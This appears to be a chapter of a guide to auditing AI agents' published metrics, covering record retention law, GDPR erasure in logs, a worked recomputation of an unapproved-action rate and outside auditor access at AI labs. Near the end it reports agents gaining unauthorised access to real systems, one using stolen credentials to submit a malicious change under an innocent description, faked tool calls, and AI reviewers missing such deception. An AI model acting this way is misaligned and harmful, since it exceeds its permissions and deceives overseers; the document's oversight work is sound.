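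None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in service by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

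The hypothetical company's refund agent is probably not high-risk, and its March runs predate the rules anyway, so the AI Act wouldn't have required the company to keep any records for the September 2027 audit.

The six-month minimum is also short compared with the time a regulator has to act. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, five years from an infringement to fine the operators it supervises. A company that keeps logs for only six months could have to explain an agent's action years after deleting the record of it.

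California and New York regulate companies that train frontier models, which both states define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same five-year rule. Neither law requires agent logs, or test records detailed enough for someone else to replicate the test.

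A 2025 New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act would have required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The duty was still in the act when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. An amendment that became law on 27 March 2026 removed it, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the act takes effect. A similar duty could return, because the state's financial regulator can add reporting or publication requirements by rule, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

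The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a longer period. Freshfields reports that signatories must keep documentation of each model for 10 years after placing it on the market. Makers of the most advanced models must also document their evaluation methods and results. The chapter on those models in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also makes reproducibility a standard for evaluations. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to requiring recomputable results, but it applies to tests of a model, not to a deployer's count of refunds.

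| Rule | What the company must keep | For how long | Could an auditor recompute a figure from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months | Only if the logs happen to hold the right fields |
| EU code of practice | Model documentation | 10 years after release | Not a deployment figure; evaluations should be reproducible |
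| SB 53 and the current RAISE Act | Unredacted versions of published documents | Five years | No |
| RAISE Act before the amendment | Tests and results, in replicable detail | Deployment plus five years | Perhaps; the aim was to let others repeat the test |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs but doesn't require that a stranger be able to recompute them, so a company could comply with a log that only its own staff can interpret. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a developer's post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that the Act really requires recomputable records, even where its wording mentions only logs. The post is right that an operator's own log proves little in a dispute eighteen months later.

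ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, may fill in some of the detail. It had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, when Smith (2026) stressed in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither it nor a European companion standard was final. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition, less than six months before the first logging duties begin. Companies that design their logs before then will have to work from a draft.

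### Thirty days, six months and eighteen months

Model providers keep their customers' data for much less time. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) gives the default retention period for OpenAI's API as 30 days, or zero for customers with a zero-retention contract. The table shows what this would mean for a run on 31 March 2026, the last day the published figure covers, if the audit began on 1 September 2027.

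| Retention period | Record can disappear from | Time before the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | 31 March 2026 | 17 months |
| 30 days | 30 April 2026 | 16 months |
| Six months | 30 September 2026 | 11 months |
| 24 months | 31 March 2028 | Still there |

With the 30-day default, the provider's copies of the earliest March runs would have expired before the month ended. A zero-retention contract is often sensible because it removes one place customers' letters could leak from. But it also makes the company's archive the only record of what the model received and returned, so the provider can't fill any gaps in it.

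Payment records usually last longer, because tax and accounting law requires companies to keep them for years, but they don't show approvals. If the harness and approval logs were gone and outside records confirmed all 8,000 irreversible actions, the auditor could again give only a range of 0% to 1.6%.

It is better to choose the retention period by working backwards from the audit. If an audit can begin 18 months after publication and a dispute about it can last another six, the company needs its records for at least 24 months. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, and a company that keeps personal data longer has to justify the longer period with a purpose of its own.

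### Erasing a person from an append-only log

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data in some situations, such as when the company no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to pursue or defend a legal claim. Keeping data so that someone can check a statistic the company chose to publish doesn't fit either exception very well.

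Append-only logs make it hard to erase data. Deleting a customer's record breaks the log's hash chain, and an auditor can't distinguish this from tampering. Write-once storage may also block the deletion until a set date years away.

There are three common remedies, and a company can combine them.

Personal content is stored in an ordinary database, and the log holds only its hash. When a customer asks for erasure, the company deletes the content, leaves the hash in place and adds an entry with the date and reason. The log's hash chain or tree still passes every check. But someone can still recover short content, such as a refund amount, by hashing guesses until one matches.

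**Salted hashes.** A salt is a random number that the program adds to the content before hashing it:

h = SHA-256(salt, content).

A salt of 32 random bytes has too many possible values for anyone to try them all. The company stores the salt beside the content and deletes both together. Each record needs its own salt, because the company could not delete a shared salt while other records still depended on it.

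**Destroying a key.** The company encrypts each person's content with a separate key and logs only the encrypted text. To erase a person's content, the company destroys their key. The encrypted bytes stay where they are, so their hashes still match, and the content becomes unreadable in every backup at once. Of the three methods, only this one works when the content itself is in write-once storage. It fails if a copy of the key survives, and it suits transcripts poorly, because one customer's letter may be full of details about somebody else who has no key to destroy.

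In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's group of national data protection authorities, classed hashing as pseudonymisation, which leaves the data personal. It warned that adding a salt makes the original value harder to guess but doesn't always prevent guessing. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, also treated hashes of personal data as generally still personal in its 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. The Board prefers storing the data and any secret salt or key off the chain, where they can be deleted.

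In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board that pseudonymised data aren't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. It depends on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the person. An outside witness that holds only the root of the March tree is therefore very unlikely to hold personal data. The company does hold personal data as long as it has the salts. Once it has really destroyed both the salts and the content, it has a good argument that the remaining hashes are anonymous, but the matter isn't settled.

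### 15,000 deleted runs

Suppose that by September 2027, customers behind 15,000 of the March runs have asked the company to erase their data, and it has deleted everything about those runs. The auditor finds 485,000 runs, of which 1,940 include an unapproved irreversible action. The manifest for the metric still lists the original total of 500,000 runs.

If none of the deleted runs included such an action, the rate was 1,940 / 500,000 = 0.39%. If all of them did, it was (1,940 + 15,000) / 500,000 = 3.39%. The records alone can't narrow this range, although the deletions affected only 3% of the runs.

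The surviving runs have a rate of 1,940 / 485,000 = 0.40%, which matches the published figure. The auditor can rely on this match only if the customers who requested erasure had the same rate as the rest. Their rate may well differ, because customers whose orders an agent mishandled have more reason to leave and request erasure.

The company can avoid the problem by keeping a stub for each run, a short record with the fields the metric needs and nothing about the person:

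```json
{
  "month": "2026-03",
  "run_type": "customer",
  "irreversible": "yes",
  "approval": "not_requested",
  "rules": ["irreversible-actions/4", "human-approval/1"]
}
```

The 15,000 stubs show 60 runs with an unapproved irreversible action. Adding these to the other 1,940 gives a count of 2,000 and a rate of exactly 0.40%.

A stub can be used to answer only the questions its fields cover. For example, the new classifier found 1,000 more runs in the March records, mostly because of deleted files. If 30 of those runs had been erased, it would find only 970. The count under the new rule would be at least 2,970, but any of the other 14,940 erased runs might also belong in it, so the rate would lie between 0.59% and 3.58%. If the stubs also named the tools, and only 500 of those 14,940 runs had used a tool that the new rule covers, the upper limit would fall to 0.69%. It makes sense to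 choose the stub's fields with two or three likely definitions in mind.

A simpler alternative is to store one tally for all the erased runs: 15,000 runs, 240 with an irreversible action, 60 of them unapproved. This also gives 0.40% and carries less privacy risk, but the auditor can't check the tally or break it down further.

### Whether stubs are lawful

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a company can keep a stub that nobody can reasonably link to a person. The Working Party's 2014 opinion gives three tests: whether someone can still single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. The stub above should pass because it has no name, run identifier, amount or exact time, and thousands of others look the same.

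Small additions to the stub can make the customer identifiable. If the stub kept "act-90b7", the company could find the customer by looking up the payment record with the same identifier. A date could also be enough, because the 60 erased runs with an unapproved action amount to only about two a day and the company still has its payment records. If only one refund on 11 March had no surviving run, the stub for that day would describe that refund, and the payment record would identify the customer.

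The stub's position in the log can also reveal the date. If a company leaves each stub in its original record's place so that an auditor can check it against the tree, the timestamps on neighbouring records show to within seconds when the erased run took place.

One way around this is to write the stubs for all 500,000 runs at the end of the month, shuffle them, and deposit a hash of the whole list with a witness on the day of publication. An outsider can compare the list's totals with the full records before any are deleted. Later erasures don't change the list, so its totals will still be 2,000 and 500,000 in September 2027. Before depositing the hash, the company should merge any combination of values that occurs only once or twice with another.

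If a regulator decided that the stubs were personal data, the company would need one of the GDPR's exceptions. The exception for statistical purposes applies if erasure would seriously impair those purposes and the company has suitable safeguards. A range of 0.39% to 3.39% is decent evidence of impairment. Still, the company should get legal advice before it designs the stub, because it can't add a missing field to runs it has already erased.

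### The risk of keeping transcripts

Stubs are fairly harmless if they leak, unlike full transcripts. METR (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that its public transcript viewer had accidentally exposed a way to query a database. The queries covered public data by default, but a bug made it possible to reach unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to hold only data from models without special restrictions, but somebody had accidentally put sensitive model data into it.

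An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the interface offline and paid a bounty. The exposure happened around May 2026, while attackers were probing METR's systems. The attackers tried this interface in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any non-public data. METR had switched the interface off early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

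METR sorts its data by sensitivity and puts the most sensitive behind information barriers, but its rules depended on every record being in the right database, and a few weren't. It now runs public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems and has extended its logging of database queries. An archive of agent records also needs query logging so that, after a leak, investigators can find out who read which records.

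Deleting transcripts early can also prevent a later audit from finding incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of stored transcripts found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The company might never have found them if it had kept only tool names and outcomes.

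The sensible compromise is to keep different data for different periods. For the March figure, it could look like this:

| Data | Runs | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts of runs with an irreversible action, and a 1% sample of the rest | 12,920 | 24 months |
| Event records with arguments and results | 500,000 | 24 months |
| Stubs, manifests and definitions | 500,000 | 10 years |

Only 2.6% of the transcripts would then be at risk. Who can access the transcripts matters as much as how many are at risk. Darinor recommends giving the harness an account that can add records but not read, change or delete them, and giving reviewers a separate account. An attacker who took over the agent could then write false entries but couldn't download old transcripts.

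### Keeping the archive usable

An archive kept for 24 months is useless if nobody can open it. A backup in the monitoring product's own format may need a licence that the company no longer pays for, so the company should export the records to a documented open format, such as JSON text or Parquet, a common format for large tables. It should store the schema and a list of file hashes with the exported records.

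Encryption adds the risk of losing the key. Suppose a custodian has a 5% chance of losing a key within 18 months. If one person holds the archive's key, there is a 5% chance that the whole of March becomes unreadable. The company can instead split the key among three custodians so that any two can restore it. The archive is then lost only if at least two of them lose their parts:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

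This assumes that the losses are independent, so the three parts shouldn't all be in one cloud account. The per-person keys should have as few copies as possible, because every extra copy makes erasure less certain. If the company backs them up, it should delete each backup after a few weeks and tell customers that erasure takes that long.

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter in a lawsuit or investigation. The company has to apply it to every process that deletes something, including the destruction of per-person keys, which is easy to forget because no file disappears. It may also have to send the hold to the model provider before the 30 days are up. Courts can also impose holds on providers directly. In May 2025, a US court in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A hold should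 be no wider than the dispute. If one customer contests the €84.50 refund, the company needs to keep that run and the records connected to it, but if an insurer contests the 0.40%, the company needs to keep the whole month's records.

The company should also test the archive at least once a year. In the test, someone restores the March files on a clean machine, using only the stored keys and instructions, and checks the hashes and the record count. A missing key or an unreadable file is much easier to deal with in March 2027, when a second copy may still exist, than once an audit has begun.

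Restoring an old backup can also bring back erased personal data. A backup from April 2026 still contains all 15,000 deleted runs, so the company needs to keep a list of their identifiers and delete those runs again after every restore, including restores done only to test the archive.

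## Carrying out the recomputation

By September 2027 the auditor has the restored archive and can start work. The first step is to check that the log is complete, because even a careful query on an incomplete log gives an unreliable rate. The auditor then runs the company's own code before correcting any records, since afterward they could no longer tell whether the published number followed from the original records.

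1. Write down the question and the tolerance before opening any records. The question is how many March 2026 runs included an irreversible action that no person had approved beforehand, under the definitions in force on 8 April 2026. The original code must return the published counts exactly. A corrected count may differ from 2,000 by up to 50 runs, the company's own limit for a restatement.
2. Obtain the metric's manifest, preferably from an outsider who has held a copy since publication.
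3. Rebuild the log's root from all the records and compare it with the root that witnesses signed on publication day.
4. Estimate completeness from the heartbeats, the sequence numbers and the payment system's log.
5. Translate records in older formats, after trying the translator on the stored test records with known answers.
6. Run the original code in its stored environment.
7. Write a second program from the manifest's definitions, without looking at the first, and run it on the same records.
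8. Read a random sample of runs by hand.
9. Find the cause of every difference.

The second program is worth writing because rerunning the original code repeats its mistakes. An AI coding agent can write the second program in minutes, but if the same model wrote the company's query, both may contain the same misreading of the definitions, so it is safer to use a different model or a person.

### Fifteen runs too many

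In the March audit, the root matches. In the fourth step, the auditor finds that the archive holds 300 more records than the harnesses counted in their heartbeats. The original code then returns exactly 2,000 and 500,000, so an auditor who stopped there would report a perfect match.

The second program finds 1,985 unapproved runs among 499,985. The original query counted run identifiers, while the second program also checks whether two runs record the same action. It finds 15 such pairs, and the payment system made only one refund for each.

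All 15 copies are among the 2,000 flagged runs, whereas a fault that copied runs at random at this rate (15 in 2,000, or 0.75%) would have produced about 3,750 copies in the whole month. The "written_by" field shows that the copies came from a review tool. Staff used the tool to look over the flagged runs in early April 2026, and it saved 15 of them back to the archive as new runs. At 20 records each, the copies account for the 300 extra records. The root still matched because the copies were already in the log when the witnesses signed it.

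| | Runs | Unapproved irreversible runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs in the archive that started in March | 520,000 | 2,600 | 0.500% |
| Test runs, excluded under the manifest's rule | −20,000 | −600 | |
| Original code and published figure | 500,000 | 2,000 | 0.400% |
| Copies saved by the review tool | −15 | −15 | |
| Second program | 499,985 | 1,985 | 0.397% |
| Unexplained difference | 0 | 0 | |

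The auditor should compare the two programs' lists of runs as well as their totals. If the original query had also missed 15 genuine cases, both programs would return 2,000 unapproved runs, but their lists would still differ on 30 runs.

The finding could read:

> The company reported that 2,000 of its agents' 500,000 runs in March 2026 (0.40%) took an irreversible action without approval. Running its original code on the stored records gives the same counts. However, 15 of the 2,000 runs are copies of runs already counted. Removing them leaves 1,985 of 499,985, or 0.397%, which still rounds to 0.40%. The copies account for the entire difference, so the outcome is "reproduced after correction".

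That outcome is one of four:

| Outcome | Condition | Example from March |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | Both programs return the published counts | No copies in the archive |
| Reproduced after correction | The counts differ, every difference has a known cause, and the corrected count is within the tolerance | 1,985 instead of 2,000 |
| Not reproducible | Missing records, rules or code leave a range that extends beyond the tolerance | 15,000 erased runs without stubs, so anywhere from 0.39% to 3.39% |
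| Contradicted | The whole possible range lies outside the tolerance | About 2,750 runs, because the classifier missed deleted files that the rule covered |

People easily confuse the last two. A figure that nobody can reproduce may still be right, and the finding should say so.

A correct number can also mislead readers. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

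The public sentence is still true under that calculation, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor should therefore comment on the published wording as well as the number, especially when the number is close to a threshold.

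### What outside auditors get to see

METR could calculate the 1.97 figure only because Anthropic had shared the private report. Any auditor depends on such access, and AI developers gave outsiders quite different terms of access in 2026.

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three people, six days in July and August | Six people, announced in October | Six weeks from early December |
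| Records | Datasets that OpenAI chose and supplied | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI set the dates covered by the investigation of the July attack. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, including one that OpenAI had asked for. The investigators could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free model credits. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotes in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI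 redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Сизов (2026) quotes the main terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

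These terms are better than those behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the central result, that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Without the removed evidence, readers can't fully test those choices or recompute the estimate. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which other auditors should copy.

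OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on every request for more access, and bars Transluce from publishing anything about models that exist only inside the company. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

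Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. The same rule makes sense for auditing a metric, because an engineer's recollection of what a field meant in March 2026 is weak evidence until someone formally attests to it or finds the old schema.

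### Are these auditors independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Gyges adds that METR's people have close social ties to those they assess, which would require an accountant to withdraw. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilots but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the programme much more restrictive than the pledge.

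In their account of the July investigation, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They received the fuller set of transcripts because OpenAI chose to invite them back after they pointed out the gaps, but they could not have required it to.

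However, they published a detailed, embarrassing account of what OpenAI's agents had done, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. So outsiders working on these terms can find and publish unwelcome facts when the company cooperates, but we can't infer much from either case about a company that doesn't cooperate.

In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside greater access. An audit of a count is easier to repeat than an assessment of a model's character, and it requires less confidential information. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to redact the March counts, 1,985 and 499,985. The auditor of the March figure should ask for read access to the whole month's records, draw the samples without the company's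 help, and keep the right to publish the counts, the outcome and any refused request.

### Reading more than people can read

The hand check in step eight quickly becomes too large for people. If an auditor reads n random runs from a group of N and finds no mistakes, then with about 95% confidence at most 3/n of the group is wrong. Ruling out more than 50 misjudged runs in a group therefore takes

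n = 3N / 50.

| Group | Runs | Runs to read | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action, no approval | 1,985 | 119 | 10 hours |
| Irreversible action, approved | 6,000 | 360 | 30 hours |
| No irreversible action | 492,000 | 29,520 | 2,460 hours |

Two people can read the first two samples in a week, but the auditor will probably want an AI model to read the third.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely on models even more heavily. Many of their transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work would have been impossible in six days without them, but the agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for a while:

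- One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- A search for faked tool calls flagged 96 transcripts but missed several known cases, including that of the agent that had founded the message board.
- An agent summarised an incident in which another agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description. It never made clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

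The last mistake is the most worrying for an audit of approvals, because the reader accepted an approval from someone who had no authority to give it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they couldn't rule it out.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, explain how to test such a reader, which they call a scanner. The seven steps are to define the purpose, prepare the logs, explore them, refine the question, build the scanner, validate it and use the results. Validation starts with a sample that covers every label, the uncertain cases and the runs that the scanner did not flag. People then label the sample, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers. Two numbers summarise the comparison. Precision P is the share of flagged cases that really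 belong, and recall R is the share of real cases that the scanner flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Their example is a scanner for runs in which an agent refused its task. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals phrased differently, so they used a model instead. At first, the model sometimes continued the task rather than grading the run. They report an F1 of 0.998 on 400 samples, but they name GPT-5 as the scanner's model and give the score for Claude Sonnet 4. The score is probably optimistic, because a single researcher labelled the validation set, and the team changed one definition in response to the results and then checked the new scanner against the same set. It is better to set aside some labelled runs for a final test.

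A score like that doesn't carry over to rare events. Suppose 50 of the 492,000 supposedly harmless runs really included an unapproved irreversible action, and a scanner finds 45 of them but wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. It flags 45 + 984 = 1,029 runs. Although it classifies 99.8% of all runs correctly, only 4.4% of its flags are right, and its F1 is 0.08. The scanner is still very useful for selecting runs to review, because a person can check all 1,029 in about 86 hours. That person should decide which runs to count as containing an unapproved irreversible action.

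Recall is harder to measure here, since a random sample of 1,000 runs would probably contain none of the 50. The auditor can mix in some of the 1,985 known cases with their labels removed and see how many the scanner finds. That share is an upper estimate of recall, because cases the company already caught are probably easier to spot. The scanner should also run on a different model from the company's classifier, or it may miss the same cases.

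Dubois and colleagues advise asking the scanner to explain its answer and cite the relevant passage, which reduces false claims and makes checking faster. They also advise revalidating the whole setup whenever the model changes. The auditor should keep the same records of the scanner as the company keeps of its classifier, because somebody may later need to recompute the audit.

### A rehearsal every quarter

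The company should test whether recomputation works before an audit. Each quarter, someone outside the team that owns the metric should recompute a figure from a year earlier using only the archive, without the live database or help from the original analyst. If they get stuck, they write down the question before anyone answers it, and the answer goes into the archive as a dated addition.

A year is long enough for people to leave and software to change, but early enough to repair a fault while the records still exist, if the company keeps them for 24 months. The figure should be drawn at random from those published in that quarter, because otherwise the team may keep only one archive in good order.

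For the first rehearsal of the March figure, in April 2027, the results might look like this:

| Measure | Result | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Working days until the first count | 6 | Unclear instructions or a broken environment |
| Questions for the original team | 4 | Facts that exist only in someone's memory |
| Difference from the published counts | 15 runs | A fault in the records, the code or the definitions |
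| Differences without a known cause | 0 | Exclusions or manual steps that nobody recorded |
| Planted faults found | 9 of 10 | Weak checks |

For the last measure, a colleague plants ten faults in a copy of the archive, such as a deleted run, a repeated record or a changed approval. Without these faults, a rehearsal that finds nothing wrong could mean either that the archive is sound or that the checks don't work.

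The number of questions is probably the most useful measure, because each question would have stopped an outside auditor. That number should fall towards zero over a few quarters. The rehearsal would have exposed the 15 copies five months before the auditor arrived, while the people who used the review tool could still explain them. It doesn't test whether the company is honest, since an employee carries it out on the company's own records.
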